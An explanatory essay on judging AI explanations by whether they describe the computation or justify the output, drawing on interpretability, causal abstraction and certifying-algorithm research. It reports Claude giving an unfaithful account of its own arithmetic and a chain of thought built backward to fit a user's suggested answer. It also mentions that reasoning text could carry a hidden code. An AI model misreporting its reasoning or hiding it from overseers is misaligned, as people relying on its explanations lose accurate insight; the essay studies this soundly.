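# Causal and Justificatory Standards for Judging an AI's Explanations

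## Two questions to ask of an AI's explanation

Many AI systems can explain their answers when asked. One example is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these explanations to find out what happened inside the system or to decide whether to believe the answer. An explanation can serve one purpose well and the other badly, even when the model is only adding two small numbers.

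The model in this example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other language models, it is a neural network, which computes through a very long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. The network turns the input text into numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using fixed weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. One run through the layers (a "forward pass") yields one such piece, and to produce longer text the network appends that piece to the input and runs again. The weights are not written by hand but adjusted in training until the network predicts text well, so its developers do not start out with a description of how the finished network does addition.

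Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such descriptions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a second network that imitates the original but is made of more readable parts called features. A feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. They then drew a graph of how features affected one another and the output for a given input.

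For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two paths. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a single feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, so that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths meet close to the output, and the model gives the answer 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

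The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer gave the method schools teach: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same set of features at work as in the bare sum, which suggests that the model had not switched from its odd parallel method to carrying.

The model's reply is correct as arithmetic. Anyone who knows column addition can follow it, and it would show that the answer is 95 even if the model had guessed. But it is mostly wrong as a report of what the model did. The 6 and the 9 do come together in the table-like feature, so that part of the reply matches something inside the network. The paths that the researchers describe don't include the carried 1 or the exact addition of the tens.

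The model's explanation may not be entirely wrong, because the tracing method is partial. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable network copies the original imperfectly, so it could in principle miss a carrying step. The evidence for the steps they did find is better, because they backed it with an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what depends on it. The same table-like feature is active when the model fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task that amounts to adding 36 to 1959. The model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. So the lookup step affects the model's answer, at least on that related task, while the only evidence for carrying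 is the model's own statement.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training rewarded whatever internal method got sums right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same account but qualifies it with "may". That caution seems right, because tracing one sum does not test where the explanation came from.

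The example raises two questions about any explanation an AI system gives. The first is whether the explanation correctly describes the factors and steps that produced the output (the causal standard). The second is whether it gives good and sufficient grounds for the output, whatever process produced it (the justificatory standard). The reply about carrying fails the causal standard but meets the justificatory one.

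### Explanations before and after the answer

The model gave its reply about carrying after it had already answered, so the reply is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a system produces once its output is fixed. Such an explanation cannot have helped to produce the output, but it may still describe the process accurately, just as a driver can say afterwards which road she took.

Users can also have a model write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called the chain of thought, can affect the answer because the network takes its own earlier words as input on every later forward pass. The model may or may not reach its answer by the steps it writes. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did.

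In a second case, by contrast, the model needed to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, by 5. The user had mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. Internally, it had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and choosing 0.8 because that number would lead to 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 4 or for the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. A chain of thought can therefore appear before an answer even though the model built it to fit that answer.

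### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems call an explanation faithful when it meets the causal standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model. They trace the term to work from 1985 and list many near-synonyms, including "fidelity", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy". In research papers, an unfaithful explanation is normally one that misdescribes the computation, though it may still be a good argument.

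Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example of plausibility without any assurance of faithfulness is a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. It is trained to produce text that looks like a human reason, and nothing in that training ties the text to what the other model did. They worry most about cases where someone takes an explanation to be a program's actual reasoning, as a judge might when shown a forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none.

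On their view, then, nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Claude's account of how it does addition is a fair example, since its wording contains no sign of the discrepancy, and researchers found it only through a laborious examination of the network's internals.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it won't match that process on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs. This fits the addition case, where one step of the stated method matches the computation and the others do not. Someone still has to decide how faithful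 is enough, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

People easily confuse plausibility with justification, partly because the usual pair of terms doesn't include one for good grounds. Claude's explanation of 95 is both plausible and correct, but these are separate merits. An argument with a hidden false step can convince people without justifying its conclusion, while a correct proof that runs to hundreds of pages may convince hardly anyone.

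More recent work often adds a measure of usefulness. Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility, defined as whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Utility does not fill the gap either. Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined a system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights would neither describe the computation nor offer any grounds for the answer.

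### Expert systems and XPLAIN

The distinction between reporting a computation and justifying it predates language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and procedures. The best-known example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman et al., 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes the explanation systems of that period as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. This was feasible because a person had written down the steps each program followed.

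In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) argued that users needed a program to justify its steps as well as describe them. His test case was an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, while others asked why a step made sense, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing one patient's dose.

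The program could answer the doctor's "how" questions by translating its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, an earlier conference paper by Swartout, prints some of these translations. In one, the program sets a reduction factor to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously. Because the explanation comes straight from the code, it matches what the program does, but it omits the medical reason for the reduction. High calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmer knew this, but the program could run without that information. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

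The old digitalis program therefore had the opposite problem from Claude's. It reported its steps correctly but gave no justification for them. Programmers could have attached ready-made text to each step giving the medical reasons, but Swartout pointed out that someone can change the code without changing the text, or the reverse, and then nothing guarantees that the text matches what the program does. A language model that learns to add in one way and to explain addition in another has much the same weakness, though the mismatch isn't due to a programmer's mistake.

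XPLAIN, the system that Swartout built, got round this by having a second program write the digitalis adviser. This automatic programmer started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller and smaller steps. It used a store of medical facts and a store of general principles, for example that a patient should get less of a drug if something about that patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. It also recorded which facts and principles had led to each step. When a doctor asked why the adviser was reducing the dose, XPLAIN built its answer from that record. The answer gave medical grounds for the step and also named the considerations that had put the step into the program. Training a neural network produces weights but no comparable record, so an explanation in words has to come from somewhere else.

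### From explanations to safety arguments

The reason XPLAIN could give for a lower dose is about hearts and drugs, whereas "I carried the 1" is about the model itself. When an AI system gives claims about the world, in words, formulas or code, as grounds for a prediction, those claims are its stated theory. A prediction here is any output that commits the system to how things are or will turn out, such as "this dose would be toxic" or a probability that it would be. Even if a stated theory doesn't mention the system, we can still ask both whether it helped produce the prediction and whether it supports the prediction.

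Theories of this kind matter for safety because people propose to rely on them. A safety argument is a chain of premises meant to show that using a system in a stated way carries acceptably low risk, and some of those premises may be about how good the system's explanations are. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to recommend doses. It might argue that this is safe because a pharmacist will read the theory behind each recommendation and reject any dose the theory doesn't support. It might argue instead that doctors who read the theories would notice if the system began to choose drugs for reasons other than the patient's good.

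Both arguments rely on the same on-screen explanation. Suppose the explanation is medically sound but played no part in producing the dose. The pharmacist can still check the dose against it, but it is much less clear what the doctors would notice. So before asking whether an AI's explanations are good enough, we need to settle whether the safety argument that relies on them needs explanations that describe the computation, support the output, or do both.

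## The causal standard, on which an explanation must describe the computation

The doctors in the hospital example read explanations to find out why the system chose a dose, so they need explanations that meet the causal standard. But describing a computation correctly can mean several things, and some are much easier to achieve than others.

Suppose the hospital's system recommends doses of an imaginary drug, and its stated theory is a simple rule. Patients get 2 mg for every kilogram they weigh, and half of that if they are over 65. A 70 kg patient aged 70 should therefore get 70 mg, which is half of 140. Three different systems could display this rule as their explanation:

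- System A computes the rule. It multiplies the weight by 2, stores the result of an age check as an internal "over 65" state, and halves the dose if that state is on.
- System B looks up stored cases. Its table has an entry for every combination of weight and age, in whole kilograms and years, and the person who filled it in used the rule. B also has an internal "over 65" state, but uses it only to print a label in larger type.
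- System C works like A, except that it cuts every dose by a tenth when the pharmacy is short of the drug.

### Five grades of faithfulness

The rule describes some of these systems better than others. Each row of the table is a harder test of the rule than the row above.

| What the explanation must do | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the outputs so far | Yes | Yes | Yes, if stock has been normal |
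| Predict outputs on new inputs | Yes | Yes, for whole kilograms and years | Only while stock is normal |
| Use terms that correspond to internal states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe how those states produce the output | Yes | No | Yes, while stock is normal |
| Leave out nothing else that matters | Yes | No | No |

Anyone can write a theory to fit results they have already seen, but predicting new results is harder. If a patient aged 70 weighs 70.4 kg, the rule gives 70.4 mg, but B has no entry for that weight and might use the one for 70 kg. For whole-number weights and ages, though, checking doses would never reveal that A and B work differently.

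Some explanation methods describe only a model's outputs. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple, readable model to a complicated model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that LIME gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically, even if their internal structures differ. LIME is adequate for someone who only wants to predict doses, but it can't show whether a system performs a halving step.

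To go further, researchers have to look inside the network. They often use a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. A probe would find the "over 65" state in both A and B. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is weak evidence that a network uses the information, and constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. B's "over 65" state has no effect on the dose, which is why the table separates having a corresponding state from using it.

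The last row is there because of cases like C. While stock is normal, the rule describes exactly how C works, but a doctor who relied on it would not expect the lower doses during a shortage. Still, an explanation can't be required to list everything. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat leaving out a variable as a formal operation, and their definition in effect guarantees that the remaining causes have the same effects however the omitted variable changes. By this test, an explanation of A can leave out the colour of the screen, but an explanation of C must include the stock level.

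### Fitting a rule and following it

Philosophers met the problem of A and B in the study of language. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that count the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, but they all end up sounding alike. Quine said that both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, meaning that they describe it correctly, but that each guides the speech of only half of them, meaning that it helps cause what they say.

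Quine thought a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers, who never learned one. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers disagreed. They thought native speakers have one particular system of rules in mind but can't put it into words. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what could count as evidence for it. Testing which sentences people accept can't distinguish between two grammars that allow the same sentences, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as which rewordings or inferences speakers are prepared to make.

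Quine also considered having the linguist ask speakers whether the real parts of a sentence "ABC" are "AB" and "C" or "A" and "BC". He objected that the linguist doesn't yet know what "real parts" means here, and is asking other people the very question that needed a test. Asking an AI system how it got its answer is less hopeless, because we can say what would make its reply true. But we still need a way to check the reply other than asking again.

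The requirement that a rule-follower can state the rule doesn't transfer well to machines. Claude can state the carrying method but apparently adds in another way, and a pocket calculator follows its program without being able to state it. The useful part of Quine's distinction is that a rule guides behavior by causing it. On that reading, the dosing rule guides only A, although it fits both A and B, at least for whole-number cases.

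### One internal cause for each axiom

If a rule can guide a system that doesn't state it, we need an account of what guiding is. The philosopher Gareth Evans offered one in 1981. He described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, or basic statements, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each name and predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the hundred sentences.

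Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory only if, for each word, a single internal state is responsible for the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. The two theories then have different consequences for forgetting and learning. A word-by-word speaker who forgets the name "John" should stop understanding all ten of its sentences at once, while someone who has memorised a hundred separate sentences could forget "John is bald" and still understand the other nine. Only the word-by-word speaker could learn a new name from a couple of sentences and then understand it with every other predicate.

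Martin Davies stated the condition generally in 1987. If a theory uses the same axiom to derive several results, the system must have a common cause for the corresponding outputs. The dosing rule uses "halve the dose over 65" for every older patient. In A, a single state causes all of those halvings, and if it failed, every older patient would get twice the intended dose. Damage to one entry in B's table would affect only patients with that weight and age. A faithful theory of B would have a separate axiom for each case, like Evans's list of a hundred axioms.

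The philosopher Crispin Wright (1986) objected to Evans's account, partly because it made it hard to see how philosophers could begin work on a theory of meaning a priori, that is, without studying actual speakers. That may well be a serious problem for a philosophical project, but it doesn't seem to be one when the subject is an AI system, since people were always going to have to examine the system in the hospital to find out whether it was running A or B.

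### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Evans and Davies could only guess at what happened inside a speaker. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress, in comparing neural networks with brains and economies, that researchers can read and change every number inside a network. They use this access in their theory of causal abstraction to define when a simple account is true of a complicated system.

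The simple account must be a causal model, which is a set of variables and a rule for how each depends on the others. An alignment pairs each variable with a group of the network's internal numbers and translates those numbers into the variable's values. For example, "over 65" might correspond to four neurons, with some patterns of activity meaning "yes" and others "no".

Now suppose a researcher changes something inside the network. There are two ways to work out the result in the terms of the simple account. The researcher can let the network run and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and use only the simple account to calculate what follows. The account is an abstraction of the network if these always agree:

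$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the state of the network after the change $i$, and $\tau$ translates that state. The translated change is $\omega(i)$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the simple account after that change. The equation must hold for every change that has a translation.

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the system on one input, called the base, but sets some internal part to the value it would have had on a different input, called the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Suppose the base is 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and the source is 4, 5 and 6. The first two source numbers sum to 9, so using that sum in the base calculation should give 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies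 the values from the suspected location during the source run, pastes them into the base run, and checks whether the network answers 12. If it still answers 6, that location doesn't play the hypothesized role.

We can do the same with the dosing systems. The base is the 70 kg patient aged 70, and the source is a patient aged 40. We replace the base's "over 65" state with the source's and leave the rest alone. Under the rule, the dose should no longer be halved, so A should recommend 140 mg, and it does. B still recommends 70 mg, because it finds the dose directly from the weight and age, and the swap changes only the type size on the label. The swap also has to work for other patients, which is Evans's and Davies's condition in experimental form. For example, it should raise the dose for a 60 kg patient aged 80 from 60 mg to 120 mg.

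A simple account rarely matches a real network on every swap, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the two match, known as interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats this proportion as a measure of how faithfully an account abstracts a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

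I would not read much into a high score without knowing which swaps were tested, because the score depends heavily on them. Suppose we try a hundred swaps of the "over 65" state, and in ninety of them both patients are on the same side of 65. Those ninety swaps change nothing, so B agrees with the rule on them and scores 90%. If every swap crosses the age limit, B scores zero. If the base and the source are always the same input, interchange accuracy is just ordinary accuracy at predicting outputs, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note.

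The researcher also chooses the alignment. In trained networks, a variable is often spread across many neurons that also have other functions, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a search for a rotation of the internal numbers, a new set of axes on which the variable is separate. A rotation is a fairly simple translation, but a sufficiently complicated translation could do the computation itself, and agreement would then reveal more about the translation than about the network.

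Before an explanation in English can be tested, someone has to decide which causal model the words express. "The dose is lower because of her age" could mean that the system halves the dose at 65 or that it reduces the dose a little every year. A swap could support one of these models and refute the other. *CAuSE* (2025), which applies causal abstraction to explanations in words, makes a related distinction between two ways of training a network on another model. Ordinary training on the other model's outputs teaches the network to mimic them, while training with interchange interventions is meant to make it mirror the other model's decision process.

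### Describing the process and taking part in it

The causal standard corresponds to what *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls "explanatory" faithfulness, although the paper also uses the term "causal" faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the written reasoning, so the model has to write the reasoning first. The causal standard requires an explanation to describe the causes of the prediction accurately, but the explanation doesn't have to be one of those causes.

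A post-hoc explanation can therefore meet the causal standard. System A could display its rule after choosing a dose, and the rule would still describe how A works, even though the dose didn't depend on the displayed text.

A chain of thought can affect a model's answer without accurately describing the reasons for it. Imagine a language model that writes "kidney function is normal" whenever it is about to recommend a full dose, and then treats that phrase as a cue to recommend one. Deleting the phrase would change the recommendation, even though the patient's kidney function played no part in it. Siegel and colleagues raise the general possibility that a model's use of words might drift away from ours or, under some training pressures, come to carry a hidden code. They also expect more capable models to solve more tasks without writing anything down, which would make it harder to ensure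 that their answers depend on the text.

Their own work tests explanatory faithfulness by adding a word to the input. In one example, a language model judged how the statement "The horses are scrawny" relates to a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. It gave a 75% probability to "neutral", meaning that the statement might or might not be true. When the researchers added the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model switched to "contradiction" with a probability of 94.4%, and explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The argument is poor, but it includes the word that changed the model's answer.

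A model could game a simple version of this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since it would then mention every word that mattered. But an explanation can also be unfaithful by including too much, so Siegel and colleagues require explanations to mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

Parcalabescu and Frank have argued that such tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they ignore its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing part of the input changes the output, we have learned that the model's reasoning depends on that part. This reply works for claims about which factors matter, but not for claims about the steps in the computation. Changing the patient's age from 70 to 40 moves the dose from 70 mg to 140 mg in both A and B, and both explanations mention age, so B would get full marks on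 this kind of test.

### Faithful to which level of the system

An AI system often has several parts, and an explanation can be faithful to how they work together without describing what happens inside each one. For example, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents REFLEX, a question-answering system that puts a layer of explicit reasoning on top of a language model.

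REFLEX turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and prompts the language model for premises that would support it. It then checks whether the model accepts each premise and whether the model judges that the premises imply the statement. It repeats this for the premises and adds the negation of each statement, which produces a network of more than 350 statements for an average question. A separate program, a constraint solver, looks for conflicts and finds the way to reduce them that carries the smallest total penalty. The penalty for changing a true or false label is larger if the language model had high confidence in it. REFLEX takes its answer from the corrected network.

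One question was about what heating ice does. The language model labeled as true the claims that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two claims together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. But it labeled that conclusion false. The solver found that the repair with the lowest penalty was to mark the conclusion as true, and REFLEX gave the correct answer.

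Kassner and colleagues call the resulting explanation faithful to the overall system's prediction, and the claim is justified because the solver's result does determine the answer. They also state that they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. The network of statements does not explain why the model accepted that melting results in a puddle. The model might have used something like a picture of melting ice, or it might have relied on the words often appearing together.

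Whether REFLEX's explanations are faithful therefore depends on the level we ask about. The same would be true in the hospital if a language model judged how well a patient would tolerate a drug and a calculator turned that judgement into a dose. A printout of the calculation would describe the last step faithfully, but it would not help a doctor who suspected the judgement was wrong.

Explanations also differ in how specifically they describe a cause. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. As an explanation of A, "The dose is half because the patient is 70" is misleading in the same way, because it suggests that a patient of 71 might get a different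 dose.

### Can a short text describe billions of operations?

A large language model may carry out billions of arithmetic operations to produce a word. A natural objection to the causal standard is that no paragraph could describe these operations, so every readable explanation must fail it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues first reply that a network's weights and arithmetic already fully describe what it does, but give people almost no understanding of it. A useful explanation has to leave out detail, and it can do so without becoming false. Assembly code, for instance, describes precisely what a computer does without tracking every bit in the hardware.

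They demonstrate this on a small network of 34 neurons, which takes two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. In the proposed description, the network checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. Four neurons correspond to the first check and four others to the second, and the description leaves out the other sixteen neurons between input and output. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the network answers "false". If we replace the values of the four neurons for the first check with their values from an input whose first pair doesn't match, neither pair counts as matching, so both the network and the description give "true". The researchers built this network by hand to fit the description and confirmed with code that the network and the description agree on every swap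 of this kind.

A network that learned its weights is a harder test. In a 2021 study, Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge logical relations between sentences. The better one, based on the language model BERT, got about 88% of the test questions right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of a logical procedure for the task. The other got about 46% right and showed no such structure. So a description far shorter than the arithmetic can capture part of what a trained network does.

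A short explanation can be faithful if it describes the computation abstractly, but some systems may have no short explanation worth reading. "It looks the dose up in a table" is short and entirely faithful to B, but it won't help anyone work out a dose, and an explanation that would is as long as the table. If a large network handles many cases by unrelated methods, a faithful account of it must be long, vague or limited to some of those cases.

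An explanation that is faithful only over a limited range of inputs may be good enough in practice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs while others matter less. A hospital could require an explanation to match the system's computation exactly for doses close to the toxic level and accept a rougher description for other doses.

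## The justificatory standard, on which an explanation must support the output

The hospital's pharmacist only has to decide whether to let a dose through. Suppose the system recommends 70 mg, half the usual 140 mg, for the 70 kg patient aged 70, and gives the dosing rule as its explanation. It makes no difference to her whether the system computed the rule or found the dose in a table. She needs to know whether the explanation is a good reason to give this patient 70 mg. For that, it has to meet four conditions:

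- Its premises are true or well supported. The patient really does weigh 70 kg, and clinical trials back the rule.
- The premises support the output as strongly as the explanation claims. Half of 140 is 70, so the arithmetic is fine. But if the rule gave a safe dose to 95% of patients in the trials, it doesn't support a claim that this dose is certainly safe.
- The explanation leaves out no known evidence that would change the verdict, such as a blood test showing that the patient's kidneys are failing.
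- A checker, meaning the person or program that decides whether the justification holds, can establish all this without trusting the source.

The standard includes the condition about the checker because people want to check an AI system's explanations when they don't yet trust the system. An argument can be good even if nobody can check it, but it doesn't help a person who is deciding whether to trust the output. If the pharmacist has to take the system's word that trials back the rule, the explanation gives her no more reason to accept the dose than the system's word alone.

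Some answers in mathematics and computing meet all four conditions completely. They are the easiest place to see what the standard asks for.

### Answers that come with a witness

Suppose a program reports that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A user who receives only that answer must either trust the program or redo its work. If the program adds "83 × 97", the user can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without having to trust the program.

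The program could have found those factors in several ways. It could have tried the prime numbers in order, reaching 83 on the 23rd attempt. It could have used the identity 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). It could also have looked the factors up or made a lucky guess. The product is 8051 in every case, so the method doesn't affect how well the factors support the answer.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that, for an input $x$, return an answer $y$ and a witness $w$, extra output that lets someone else check the answer. A separate checker accepts the triple $(x, y, w)$ only if $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$. For example, if $x$ is 8051 and $y$ is "composite", $w$ can be the pair 83 and 97, whose product is 8051.

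The checker has to be sound, which means that it never accepts a bad justification. A checker that only multiplied the two numbers would accept 1 × 7 as proof that 7 is composite, so the checker must also confirm that both factors are greater than 1. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. If the program had offered 83 × 87, which is 7221, the checker would have rejected the triple even though 8051 is composite.

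The right kind of witness depends on the answer. In one of McConnell and colleagues' examples, a program decides whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. The witness for a yes is such a coloring, and the witness for a no is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colors would have to alternate around that loop, so two points of the same color would meet where it closes. The user only needs to see why the loop rules out a two-coloring, and doesn't need to know the theorem that every network without a two-coloring contains an odd loop.

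This approach lets users trust a short program instead of a long one. Mehlhorn and Näher adopted it for LEDA, their software library, after at least two of its major programs turned out to be wrong when first released. One LEDA program, which finds the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network, has 280 lines of code, while its checker has 26. A short checker is also easier to prove correct. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah describes earlier work in which she and her colleagues proved checkers from LEDA correct.

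McConnell and colleagues also consider using a complete record of the program's computation as the witness. Such a record would fully meet the causal standard. They reject it because proving that the record supports the answer would amount to proving the whole program correct. When a faulty program gives a wrong answer, the record accurately shows how the program reached it. The record can therefore serve as a witness only if it comes with a proof that the program always gives correct answers, and most of the justification would then come from that proof.

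The checker must also use the original input. Someone checking a program that sorts lists must compare the output with the list the user supplied, because a program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every list would pass a check for order alone. For the same reason, the pharmacist should take the patient's weight from the chart and not from the explanation.

### Proofs that come with programs

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, George Necula (1997) applied a similar idea to checking whether software from untrusted sources is safe to run. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that outside programs may perform and under what conditions. The program's supplier sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it.

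The owner has to trust the policy and the proof checker, but not the stranger. A digital signature only identifies the person or tool that produced the program, and Necula points out that trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, tampering is harmless because most changes to the program or the proof make the check fail, and any altered program that still passes is also safe.

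However, a proof supports only the claim it proves, which can be narrower than it sounds. Necula's main example is a short function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, its result is an integer. It doesn't show that this integer is the sum, so a function that ignored the list and returned 0 would satisfy the same policy. This matters for proposals to build "guaranteed safe" AI on proofs, because someone has to make sure the policy covers the harms people care about.

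### Models that learn to prove their answers

People write certifying algorithms by hand, knowing in advance what the witness should look like. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) asked whether a neural network could learn to produce witnesses for its own answers. In their setup, a model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a verifier, a checker that people have programmed and proved sound. The exchange may take several rounds of questions and replies.

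The verifier may use random choices, so the definition of soundness allows a small error $s$. For every input $x$ and every wrong answer $y$,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } y \text{ for } x] \le s$$

This must hold no matter what the verifier interacts with, even an opponent that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code.

The model itself has a weaker guarantee, called its verifiability, which is the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer when the input is drawn from a particular distribution. A model with a verifiability of at least $\beta$ answers correctly with a probability of at least $\beta - s$. This is an average, so the model may still fail to prove its answer to any particular question, but the user will know when it has failed. If she knew only that a model scores 90% on an algebra test, she couldn't tell whether it had answered her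 own question correctly.

Amit and colleagues tested this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The witness is a pair of multipliers, 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53.
- The multipliers produce 53, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The division shows that 53 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53. A wrong answer always fails one of the checks, so $s$ is zero. For example, the number 1 divides both inputs, but no whole-number multiples of them add up to 1.

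A small network trained only to give answers was right for 99.8% of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, but it couldn't prove any of them. A second network, trained on examples with witnesses, was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time, so for more than a third of the pairs it gave a correct answer without a valid proof. When the training examples also included some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the multipliers, the proportion of proved answers rose to 96.0%.

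The researchers checked whether this last network was carrying out Euclid's algorithm in its output. If so, it should have failed on pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, but it also proved its answers for some of those pairs. An accepted answer was correct regardless of how the network produced it.

The method requires a verifier, though, and researchers can write one only for a task with a precise definition of a correct answer. Nobody can write a comparable verifier for the claim that a dose will be toxic to a particular patient. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

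### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some with machine-checked proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems.

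The machine-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and the rest had proofs only in ordinary mathematical writing. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes.

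On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cited Retraction Watch. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some because of problems with the proofs. It is not clear who found the sign error. OpenAI credited its internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credited outside experts.

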